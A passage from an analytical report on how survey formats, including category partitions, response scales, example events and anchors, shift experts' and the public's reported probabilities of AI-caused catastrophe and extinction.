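These experiments were small, with 42 to 144 participants each, all students. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 American adults, after publishing their plan. They randomly gave about half the participants the two-possibility wording throughout and the rest the other wording. The last column of the table applies the weighted average to their results, dividing the difference between the mean answers by the difference between the equal shares.

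| Event | Equal share under each wording | Mean answer under each wording | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title among seven teams | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises the most of 30 stocks | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
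| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

The weekday and job questions showed clear effects, and the Sunday question showed a smaller one. The lacrosse result passed one statistical test and failed another. Neither the IBM question nor the gamble showed a reliable difference. In one group 21% chose the gamble and in the other 24% did, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies came out as expected. They decided only afterwards that the study with three questions would count as one of these if two of the three did. The effect on the job question was nearly as large as in the original, and the effects on the Sunday and weekday questions were about half their original size.

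The IBM question may have failed partly because participants had already answered similar ones. Among those who saw it first, the means were 21.9% and 13.9%, but only one of two tests met the stricter standard the team had set for this extra analysis.

The average *w* in the table is about 0.2, but the values range from almost 0 to nearly 0.5, so there is no standard figure to apply to a survey about AI. The participants also never saw a list of categories. A list might have a stronger effect than a change of wording, because it shows respondents the categories directly.

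In 2005, Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen published five studies in which people judged the probabilities of listed events, a task much closer to the AI surveys. They found a similar tendency towards equal shares. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts, who advise others on how to judge probabilities, showed it. It is hard to say how strong the tendency would be among AI researchers, because they know a great deal about AI but nobody has experience of AI killing a million people.

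### The gap between 9% and 16.2%

The 2023 survey offers a rough test because it asked about terrible outcomes in two formats. In one, respondents assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report that "extremely bad" received a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. In the other, respondents gave a single probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2% and the median was again 5%.

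A single probability implicitly divides the possibilities in two, since the outcome happens or it doesn't, so the equal share is 50%. If the number of categories caused the entire gap between the means, and *p* and *w* were the same in both formats, then:

five categories: 0.2*w* + (1 − *w*)*p* = 0.09

two categories: 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*)*p* = 0.162

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.3*w* = 0.072, so *w* = 0.24. Substituting this into the first gives 0.048 + 0.76*p* = 0.09, so *p* is about 5.5%. On this reading, the researchers' considered view is well below both published means, and the equal share accounts for 4.8 of the 9 percentage points in one format and 12 of the 16.2 in the other.

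The estimate of *w* is close to the average from the psychology experiments, but it depends on assuming that the pull is equally strong with two categories and with five. In the counting account, the pull should be stronger with five, and then the model doesn't fit at all. If all respondents had the same head start and imagined the same number of cases, a mean of 16.2% on the direct question would imply at least 10.9% on the five-category question, even if every respondent thought the outcome impossible.

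### Other explanations for the gap

The two questions differ in more than their format. The five-category question covers anything extremely bad and asks respondents to assume that very capable AI will exist. The direct question covers only extinction and severe disempowerment, without that assumption. Both differences should make the direct answers lower, yet they were higher, so the format's effect could be even larger than the calculation suggests. However, some respondents may consider permanent disempowerment under benevolent AI only "on balance bad", or even good, and so count it in the direct question but not under "extremely bad". The five-category question also reminds people that AI could turn out well, which might lower their estimates for reasons unrelated to equal shares.

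Wording matters even when the number of categories stays the same. The mean answer to the direct question was 16.2% when it asked about any AI advances, 14.4% when it covered only the next 100 years, and 19.4% when it asked about humans being unable to control AI. Respondents gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from any AI advances, although it can't be more probable because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The same algebra gives a *w* of 0.18 for the 100-year version and 0.35 for the loss-of-control version. The three means span 5 percentage points, not far short of the 7.2 that the number of categories is supposed to explain.

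The 2022 results are a bigger problem for the idea that the format caused the 2023 gap, because the format should have caused a similar gap a year earlier. The 2022 survey included the same five-category question and the same direct question about AI advances, but the means were 14% and 15.7%, which makes *w* only about 0.06. Only 149 people answered the direct question that year, so sampling error allows *w* to be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.18, but even the top of that range is below the 2023 estimate. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points while the direct answers barely moved. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of AI researchers in which the same five categories produced a median of only 2% for "extremely bad". Something other than the number of categories must be able to shift these answers considerably.

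### Why the medians agree

The equal medians rule out the simplest version of the model. If everyone had a *w* of 0.24, the pull alone would make every answer to the direct question at least 12% (0.24 × 50%), but 53% of respondents answered below 10%. It would also make the answer for each of the five categories at least 4.8% (0.24 × 20%), but more than a third of respondents gave zero to "extremely good", "extremely bad" or both.

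The pull could still be strong for a minority. Suppose 24% of respondents have no opinion and give equal shares, while everyone else reports what they believe. The minority would answer 20% in one format and 50% in the other, which would produce the same means as before. But the medians could stay equal, since both answers are above 5%. An average pull of 0.24 would then not describe the typical respondent.

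The spread of the direct answers limits how large this minority could be. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. The bottom of that range can't exceed the median of 5%, so the top can't exceed 24%, and at most a quarter of respondents answered above that. On the five-category question, one in ten gave "extremely bad" at least 25%. If a similar share gave such high answers to the direct question because they believed them, at most about 15% of respondents could have answered 50% out of ignorance. They would account for at most 4.5 of the 7.2 points, and wording or something else would have to explain the rest.

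The agreement between the medians is less impressive than it looks because respondents tend to choose round numbers. On the five-category question, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. With so many answers at one number, many could rise or fall without moving the median. The share answering at least 10% did differ between formats, at 38% on the five-category question and 47% on the other.

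The best evidence from this survey would come from comparing each person's two answers. The journal version of the paper confirms that every respondent received the five-category question and one of the three direct questions, but it doesn't report this comparison. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised data, so another researcher could make it. If the format affected everyone equally, each person's direct answer should be about 7 points higher than their five-category answer. If a minority gave all five categories equal shares, most people's two answers should match, while a few people's would rise from 20% to 50%. However, people who remember their first answer may try to be consistent, so a small difference wouldn't prove that the format has little effect.

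### Are the Delphi results pulled towards 20%?

In the Delphi study, the equal share for catastrophe was also 20%, and the panel's mean probabilities for the top-ranked risks were close to it. This suggests that the scale may have influenced the answers, but experts who believed the chance was 20% would have given the same ones.

The table uses the 2023 survey's value of 0.24 to illustrate the effect of a pull of that size. The value is too doubtful to use for a correction.

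| Risk | Reported chance of catastrophe | Considered probability if *w* = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| False information | 12.8% | 10.5% |
| Any risk reported at 10% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Any risk reported at 5% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

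The highest figures hardly change, and the top two rise slightly because they are already above the equal share. Anyone who thinks 21.5% is absurdly high therefore can't blame the five categories. The lower figures are much more fragile. The finding that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe could appear even if the experts thought some of those catastrophes almost impossible. Some of the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual might also fall below that level.

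A pull would also make the risks look more alike than the experts believe they are, and policies look less effective. With a *w* of 0.24, every difference would shrink to 76% of its real size. In the experts' answers, pragmatic mitigations reduced the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. With that *w*, their considered estimate of the reduction would be about 13 points.

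At least one panellist plainly avoided equal shares. Explaining a rating for discrimination by AI systems under business as usual, this expert gave 70% to "substantial" harm, 30% to "severe" and nothing to the other three levels. Saeri and colleagues also say that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a panel mean near 20% doesn't show that many of them gave equal shares.

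The team accepts that biases may have inflated the experts' judgments, but replies that the results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is some reassurance that the panel was not wildly out of line, but it is a weak test for partition dependence. With a *w* of 0.24, a considered probability of 1% would become 5.6%, which is still within a factor of ten. Partition dependence of this size would inflate a judgment by more than a factor of ten only if the considered probability were below about 0.5%. The Metaculus question that the team cites also has a much lower death threshold, so it isn't a forecast of the same outcome.

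### Splitting the top category

If the pull exists, a researcher can raise the reported chance of catastrophe by dividing "catastrophic" into smaller categories, because each new category would draw its own equal share. Splitting the top one of *n* categories into *m* gives *n* + *m* − 1 categories, so the equal share for all catastrophes together is *m*/(*n* + *m* − 1).

Take a respondent who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and suppose again that *w* is 0.24 in every format.

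| Format | Equal share for all catastrophes | Reported chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels, as in the Delphi study | 20% | 12.4% |
| Top level split in two | 33% | 15.6% |
| Top level split in four | 50% | 19.6% |
| Each of the four lower levels split in two | 11% | 10.3% |
| Catastrophe, yes or no | 50% | 19.6% |

The respondent's belief is the same in every row, but the highest answer is nearly double the lowest. Adding a sixth level for more than 100 million deaths would therefore probably increase the total for levels 5 and 6. If a survey made this change between two waves, a rise in the reported chance of catastrophe might be due entirely to the added level.

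Some of the increase might be justified, if seeing the new category gave respondents good reasons to raise *p*. The formula can't separate a justified increase from the pull, and it gives no reason to think the five-level answer is more accurate than the eight-level one.

### An experiment that would settle it

Neither the Delphi study nor the 2023 survey tested the effect of the number of categories on its own. A researcher could do this with a split-sample experiment, in which randomly assigned groups answer different versions of the same question. Only the categories would change, not the outcome, assumptions or deadline. The five formats in the table above would be good versions to compare.

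Partition dependence predicts that splitting the top level will raise the reported chance of catastrophe and that splitting the lower levels will reduce it. If long lists simply tire or confuse people, there is no obvious reason for the two splits to have opposite effects. The model also predicts roughly the same answers from the yes-or-no version and the version with the top level split in four, as long as *w* doesn't change with the number of categories. If the counting account is right, the pull should be stronger in the version with more categories, so respondents who think catastrophe unlikely should give higher answers in that version.

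The researcher would need to publish the full distribution of answers as well as the means. Clusters of answers at 50% in the yes-or-no version and 20% in the five-level version would suggest that a minority of respondents give each category an equal share, while a smaller shift among nearly everyone would suggest that the format moves most answers toward equal shares. Asking all groups a follow-up question in the same format, such as how many deaths they expect, would help show whether the categories had changed people's beliefs or only how they reported them.

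If answers vary as much as they did on the direct question in 2023, a comparison of the yes-or-no and five-level versions would need about 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a *w* of 0.24, and about 920 per group for a *w* of 0.1. The 2023 survey had 2,704 answers to its five-category question, enough for either comparison, but no risk in the Delphi study had more than 163 raters, which is too few to split into two groups of either size.

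## How the other items and the listed options shift an answer

Two surveys can divide their scales identically and still get different answers about the same risk, because people judge each item by comparing it with the others. An accident that kills 1,000 people seems worse in a list of data breaches than in a list of nuclear wars. Respondents also take cues from the listed options, and tend to assume that the middle ones are typical. Psychologists have demonstrated both effects in randomised experiments. Critics have said that some AI surveys cause these effects, but those surveys included no such test, so the effects are plausible but unproven for AI.

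### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people compare an item with the others in two ways. They consider where it falls between the lowest and the highest, and how many of the others it exceeds. His range-frequency theory combines these in a weighted average:

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

*J* is the judgment, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. *R* is the item's position in the range, which is its distance from the lowest item divided by the distance from the lowest to the highest. *F* is its rank, expressed as the share of the other items it exceeds. The weight *w* sets the balance between *R* and *F*, and is unrelated to the *w* in the previous section. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies the same theory to students' satisfaction with their universities.

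Suppose a respondent with *w* = 0.5 uses a scale from 1 to 7 to rate an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, and thinks of deaths in orders of magnitude. If the other events kill 1, 10, 100 and 10,000 people, the accident is three of the four steps from the least deadly event to the deadliest, so *R* = 3/4. It is also worse than three of the four other events, so *F* = 3/4. *J* is then 0.75, and the rating is 1 + 6 × 0.75 = 5.5.

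If the other events instead kill 1, 1 million, 100 million and 1 billion people, the range covers nine orders of magnitude, so *R* = 3/9. The accident is worse than only one of the four, so *F* = 1/4, and the rating falls to 2.75. The last row of the table has the same wider range, but most of its events are small.

| Deaths in the five events | *R* | *F* | Rating of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
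| 1; 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 1; 1,000; 1 million; 100 million; 1 billion | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 1; 10; 100; 1,000; 1 billion | 0.33 | 0.75 | 4.25 |

According to the theory, the other items can't reverse the order of two events, because the worse event always has both the higher *R* and the higher *F*. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the other scenarios could have affected how many researchers were highly concerned about each one, but under this theory they wouldn't have made any one respondent rate false information above engineered viruses.

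Averages over a whole list are much less informative. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* explains that rank contributes the same amount to the average however the items are distributed, because every list has the same ranks, so only the range part can change the average. In the example, the five events in the first list would average 4.0 and those in the second about 4.2, although the second list contains roughly 100,000 times as many deaths. An average survey rating of 4 for "AI risks" might therefore reflect little more than the middle of the scale.

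The rubric that Saeri and colleagues gave their Delphi panel partly guards against this, because it puts an accident with 1,000 deaths at level 4 whatever else the expert is rating. It is less effective where it relies on words such as "widespread" or "systematic", which experts can interpret by comparison with the other risks. Each expert also rated only some of the risks, so they didn't all have the same list in mind. A specialist in fraud and toxic content might have a different idea of "severe" from a specialist in bioweapons. This could have affected the ratings, but the study wasn't designed to detect it.

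### How good is the evidence?

The theory has support from a wide range of experiments. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* cites studies of how people rate the sweetness of drinks, hypothetical tips, wages and personalities. Context also affects judgments of quantities that have natural end points. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* (Ren, Wang and Zhang, 2018), people saw arrays of black and white dots and estimated what share were one colour. The possible answers ran from 0 to 100%, as they do for probabilities, but people's estimates still depended on the average and spread of the shares they saw.

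Some evidence suggests that context changes perception as well as how people use the scale. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that showing more or fewer blue items changed which colours people called blue. When one colour made up 90% of the items, judgments of similarity also changed, even though people didn't have to name a category. However, a competing theory, in which people keep adjusting the boundary between categories, predicted the naming results just as well as Parducci's theory did.

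Judging AI catastrophes is very different from the tasks in these experiments. People can taste a drink or count dots, but they have to imagine an engineered pandemic, and the worst outcome they consider may not be on the questionnaire. If someone always has extinction in mind, the upper end of their range would be fixed, and the listed items would matter less. The weight *w* also has to be estimated from data, so the fall from 5.5 to 2.75 illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect in a real survey.

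### Contraction bias

The psychologist E. C. Poulton catalogued the ways people misjudge quantities. One is contraction bias, in which people overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so their answers cluster towards the middle. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged shares of dots.

If *c* is the centre and *x* is the answer without the bias, a simple version is:

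answer = *c* + *k*(*x* − *c*)

Here *k* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a stronger pull. With a centre of 4 and a *k* of 0.8, the ratings of 5.5 and 2.75 for the accident would become 5.2 and 3.0. Contraction therefore hides part of the difference that the two lists create. It would also hide real differences between risks by making the worst seem less bad and the mildest seem worse. Researchers disagree about whether the centre is the middle of the scale, the average of everything a person has judged so far, or something close to the last few items.

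In the Delphi study, contraction would be very hard to tell apart from partition dependence. An expert who gave each of the five severity levels 20% would produce a mean severity of 3, the middle of the scale. Mean ratings near 3 could come from contraction, partition dependence, or a sincere belief that the harm will be moderate.

### What respondents read into the options

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz argued that survey respondents treat a list of options as part of a conversation, though researchers often treat it as a neutral way to record an existing opinion. People in conversation try to say only what is relevant, so respondents assume that the researcher had a reason for choosing these options. Respondents can then reasonably guess that the middle of the list is typical and the ends are unusual.

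Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, tested whether the listed options shift an answer by asking 132 adults how much television they watched each day. The first option on the low scale was half an hour or less, and the last was more than two and a half hours. The high scale had one option for everything up to two and a half hours and five for longer times. On the low scale, 16.2% of people reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the high scale. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated this experiment and others with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten of the thirteen effects replicated consistently, including the television effect.

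Schwarz and Hippler (1990) argue in *Response alternatives* that people don't remember each evening of television separately, so they have to estimate, and they base the estimate partly on the scale. The effect was stronger when people reported on someone else's behaviour, and it disappeared when they could first look through a television guide. This is worrying for AI surveys because respondents asked about human extinction have no memories or guide to consult.

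The scale can also affect later answers. People who used the low television scale found themselves near its top, and afterwards said that television played a bigger part in their leisure time. In another experiment, doctors were more likely to consider a symptom serious if the patient had reported having it "twice a week" on a low-frequency scale. A survey that asks for the probability of an AI disaster and then for the respondent's level of concern could have the same problem, because ticking one of the highest boxes might make people think they are more worried than average.

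The numbers beside the labels can also affect answers. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, reported a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale was numbered 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the lowest six points, compared with 13% when it was numbered −5 to +5. A follow-up found an effect of similar size when 101 students rated their parents, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a reluctance to give oneself a negative score. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it is next to a 0, and outright failure when it is next to a −5.

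The numbers on a scale could distort answers about AI in the same way. Respondents could take "not at all beneficial" to mean that AI makes no difference if the label is next to a 0, but that it does serious harm if the label is next to a −5. A researcher comparing two polls with different numbering might mistake this effect for a change in opinion. The Delphi scale should be less vulnerable because it describes each of its five levels in detail.

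### A list with fourteen options under 10%

In a 2021 survey, AI safety researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They chose from 33 options between 0.0001% and 100%. A researcher who had recently run a similar survey objected that the scale made low answers look normal, because fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%.

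The middle option on this list was 20%, whereas on an evenly spaced list it would have been 50%. The 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. The critic's own survey had let 44 people write any number, and the comparable question had a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. That question left out catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse of AI, so its answers should have been lower than those of the 75 respondents.

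The best experimental support for the criticism comes from psychiatry. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave people short descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. One group answered in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%. The other chose from thirteen options, five of which were below 10% and the highest of which was "greater than 40%". The first study tested 191 volunteers, mostly students, and a second repeated the test with 137 forensic clinicians, who assess such patients professionally.

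| | Steps of 10% | List with small probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability, volunteers | 44% | 12% |
| Mean probability, clinicians | 41% | 19% |
| Answers of 10% or less, volunteers | 10.8% | 67.7% |
| Answers of 10% or less, clinicians | 20.0% | 49.3% |

People using the two scales ranked the patients in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.95 among the volunteers and 0.99 among the clinicians. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had used the options like a rating scale, paying attention to an answer's position and hardly any to its number. Volunteers typically began calling a patient dangerous at 60% on one scale and 20% on the other, each about 60% of the way up its list. The clinicians called about a third of the patients dangerous on either scale, even though the probabilities they reported differed greatly.

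If AI researchers behave like the clinicians, the 2021 list could have lowered their answers considerably. But the two surveys also reached different people. Among respondents who named an employer, 19% of those in the critic's survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, compared with 2% in the other. The MIRI staff gave a mean of 80%, while respondents who named a different employer gave a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. Counting only those who named a different employer reduces the gap between the surveys' means from about 17 points to 5, although the medians remain 16 points apart. Differences in wording and in the other organisations invited could also account for some of the gap.

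The long list also had the advantage of letting people report small risks. A scale in steps of 10% would have forced anyone who believed the risk was 0.5% to choose between 0% and 10%. Slovic and Monahan's patients were invented, so there were no real outcomes to compare the answers with, and the experiment can't show which list produced more accurate ones.

### Seven bins at a Harvard book talk

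Kestin and Soares (2026) spaced the options quite differently in a more recent survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, choosing from seven options: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

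Eighty-nine audience members answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin. Kestin and Soares replaced each answer with the midpoint of its bin and calculated a mean of 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. They compared the figures from before the event with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who wrote in their own numbers for nearly the same question. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

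Using midpoints can explain at most 10 points of the 34-point difference between the means. It turns an answer of 5% into 12.5%, but it moves no answer by more than 10 points, so it can't move the mean by more than that either. At least 24 points must have other causes. Kestin and Soares mention several, including the bins themselves, the years between the surveys, and an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also note that people who chose to attend this talk were probably unusually worried about AI.

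The bins may also have influenced which answer people chose. The middle bin, labelled "roughly a coin flip", would look like the typical view to anyone who reads a scale as Schwarz describes. A respondent who thought the chance was 10% would have ticked the second of seven bins, labelled "unlikely". On the 2021 list, 10% was the fifteenth of 33 options, close to the middle.

Before the talk, the audience's answers averaged 50.5%, and 57% of them were at 40% or higher. Random ticking would average 50% and would also put 57% of answers at 40% or higher, because four of the seven bins are in that range. People weren't ticking at random, since 61% chose the same bin again after the talk, compared with 14% expected by chance. Still, either an audience with firm views or one that drifted towards the middle of the scale could have produced these averages.

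The change during the event is more reliable than the comparison with AI researchers, because people used the same bins both times. A third of them moved to a higher bin and 7% moved to a lower one. The bins can't easily explain that difference, although social pressure after a persuasive talk might. The average change of 6 points does depend on the bins' midpoints.

### Three futures and no stagnation

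Options can also influence answers by leaving something out. In the first wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate.

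*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an essay from November 2025, objected that even the survey's slow scenario required a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could write songs as good as a major label's. The essay argued that the lowest option should have been a future in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly. Without that option, panellists might take substantial progress as their starting point and adjust from there.

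A LEAP report author replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". The author thought the panel sophisticated enough to understand this. Some panellists believed that AI had already reached the slow scenario. More scenarios would have lengthened the survey and could have lowered the quality of the answers, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. The author agreed that framing always matters and said the institute was testing for it.

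The reply shows that the options covered every future, but that doesn't rule out an effect on the answers, since the television scales covered every possible answer too. Schwarz and Hippler also report that people rarely give an opinion that is missing from a list, even when the list includes "other". Panellists might therefore have thought less about stagnation because it was merged with slow progress. The large share for the middle scenario fits Schwarz's account, whereas a pull towards equal shares would bring all three closer to 33%. But the large share would also fit if most experts thought moderate progress likely.

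AI has since surpassed much of what the slow scenario describes in software and research, so the scenario looks less demanding now than it did to its critic. That doesn't show whether the missing option changed the forecasts in 2025. Testing this would have required giving a random half of the panel a version with a stagnation scenario.

The critic also noticed that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability. Someone could be 51% or 99% sure that 30% of panellists would choose "slow", and would answer 30% either way. The institute had reported these shares as the chances of each scenario, and it corrected the report in December 2025.

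### Item order and practice items

The order of the questions can change the comparisons people make. Schwarz and Hippler describe an experiment in which Germans rated drinks as more typically German after rating vodka than after rating beer. Estimating how many Germans drink vodka had the same effect, but estimating vodka's calories had none, so the earlier question has to concern the same quality as the later one. By analogy, asking how many people an engineered pandemic would kill might make deepfakes seem milder in the next question, but asking how soon AI could design a virus probably wouldn't.

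The order of the options can also affect answers. People who read a list of opinions tend to favour the early ones, and people who hear it tend to favour the late ones, provided the opinions seem plausible to them. Schwarz and Hippler found that such effects were rare when the options formed an ordered scale. This fits the 2021 critic's guess that listing the low probabilities first had made little difference. However, the direction of a scale matters more when the scale is long, and the one the critic discussed had 33 options.

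Researchers can make the comparisons more uniform by starting with practice items that cover the full range of severity. If respondents first rated the death of all eight billion people, and then either of the first two lists in the table above, range-frequency theory implies that the accident with 1,000 deaths would score about 3.7 among the mild events and 2.5 among the severe ones. The gap would shrink from 2.75 points to 1.2, but some of it would remain because the practice item fixes the top of the range but not the accident's rank. Ren and colleagues also found that people adapted from one trial to the next, so an extinction scenario at the start of a questionnaire may have little influence by the twentieth risk.

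## Example events and formats for small probabilities

Researchers can show respondents events with well-established probabilities, such as a coin landing tails or a person dying from lightning, to help them judge events whose probabilities nobody knows. When the Forecasting Research Institute both did this and changed the answer format in a survey about human extinction, the median probability fell by a factor of 750,000.

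Small probabilities matter to severity because surveys usually report the worst outcomes as probabilities. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so estimates differ only in how likely it is. The same group of people gave both 2% and 1 in 30 million as their median probability of extinction caused by AI. The first amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and the second to about 270, roughly the toll of one airliner crash.

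### The tournament and its public survey

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants forecast the chance of human extinction, which the organisers defined as 5,000 or fewer survivors, and of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity within five years. They first answered in private and then argued in teams. The institute paid prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates found most useful.

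The institute also gave some of the questions to 912 members of the public. Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament with the institute, describes them as college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. They answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering whether the institute had learned anything from its specialists that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

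The institute then asked the same sample a different version of the question, which listed ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death from lightning in a person's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100.

| Group and question | Median chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
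|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Both are drops of nearly six orders of magnitude.

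No other effect in this report is nearly as large. Volunteers' mean answers on Slovic and Monahan's two lists of probabilities differed by a factor of less than four. Argument also had a small effect by comparison. Over the four months of the tournament, the experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction went from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%.

The median for AI was a similar fraction of the median for all causes together in both formats: 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" version. The public seems to have had a fairly stable idea of how much AI contributes to the danger, but almost none of how large the danger is.

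### Three changes at once

The follow-up replaced percentages with "1 in X", added the ten examples, and asked people a question they had already answered. Because these changes came together, the design can't establish whether the examples caused the whole drop or whether the percentages had inflated the earlier answers.

The change to "1 in X" could itself affect answers. People mostly meet percentages in forecasts of elections or rain, where the numbers run from about 5% to 95%, and they meet "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. A blank after "1 in" might therefore suggest that the researcher expects a large number. The format also doesn't allow an answer of zero. Even among the tournament's trained participants, 7 out of 163 put the chance of AI-caused extinction at exactly 0 (Grilo, 2024, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*). Anyone in the public sample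 who had written 0% would have had to invent a very large X instead.

The examples could affect answers by showing people how widely probabilities below 1% can differ, which they may never have thought about, and by giving them numbers to copy. Karger says the institute later surveyed the public again with a list that left out the least likely events, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. He gives no figures for this follow-up. If someone would choose the lowest number on any list, the list determines the number, and the answer shows only that the person thinks extinction is at least as unlikely as every event listed.

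Repeated asking is the easiest of the three to overlook. In ordinary conversation, someone asked the same question twice may assume their first answer was wrong. Here the second version came with a list of very unlikely events, which might have made the expected correction fairly obvious.

### Anchors at both ends

Anchoring could have affected both versions. A percentage scale runs from 0 to 100, so people may start somewhere in the middle and adjust down too little. The examples in the other version may have pulled answers down towards 1 in 300,000 or 1 in 10 million. If so, the public's belief is somewhere in the wide gap between 1 in 30 million and 2%.

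A simple model can test whether anchoring alone is a plausible explanation. It treats the answer as a weighted average of the anchor and the person's belief, measured in orders of magnitude:

log(answer) = *a* log(anchor) + (1 − *a*) log(belief)

Here *a* is the strength of the anchor, from 0 to 1. Suppose the percentage version anchors people at 50% and the other version anchors them at 1 in 10 million. These anchors are 6.7 orders of magnitude apart, and the median answers about AI were 5.8 apart, so *a* = 5.8/6.7 = 0.86, which leaves a weight of only 0.14 for the belief. Solving for the belief gives about 1 in 30 billion. If the percentage anchor were 10% instead, the belief would be below 1 in 10 billion billion.

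Those figures are not credible as anyone's opinion about AI. The second median, 1 in 30 million, is lower than the supposed anchor of 1 in 10 million, so the model can only produce it from a belief that is lower still. Unless people anchored on something rarer than the presidency, they must have been doing more than moving their answers towards a number on the page.

An older experiment suggests how strong anchoring usually is on questions about death. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from 41 causes, ranging from botulism to heart disease. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and another that electrocution kills 1,000. Both statements were true, but the motor vehicle group's estimates for the other causes were often two to five times as high as the other group's.

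The two anchors differ by a factor of 50, so a shift by a factor of two implies an *a* of about 0.2, and a shift by a factor of five implies an *a* of about 0.4. Anchoring of that strength would be a serious problem in any survey, but it is less than half as strong as it would have to be to explain the tournament result. However, people had read about many of the causes of death in newspapers and knew some victims. They know less about extinction, so *a* might well be higher there.

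Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. If the same pattern holds for catastrophes, people will tend to overestimate the chance of the least likely ones, whichever anchor they see. However, the study compared estimates with mortality statistics, and the true probability of AI-caused extinction might not be small, so the finding doesn't establish that people overestimate it.

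### An anchor that changes only the scale

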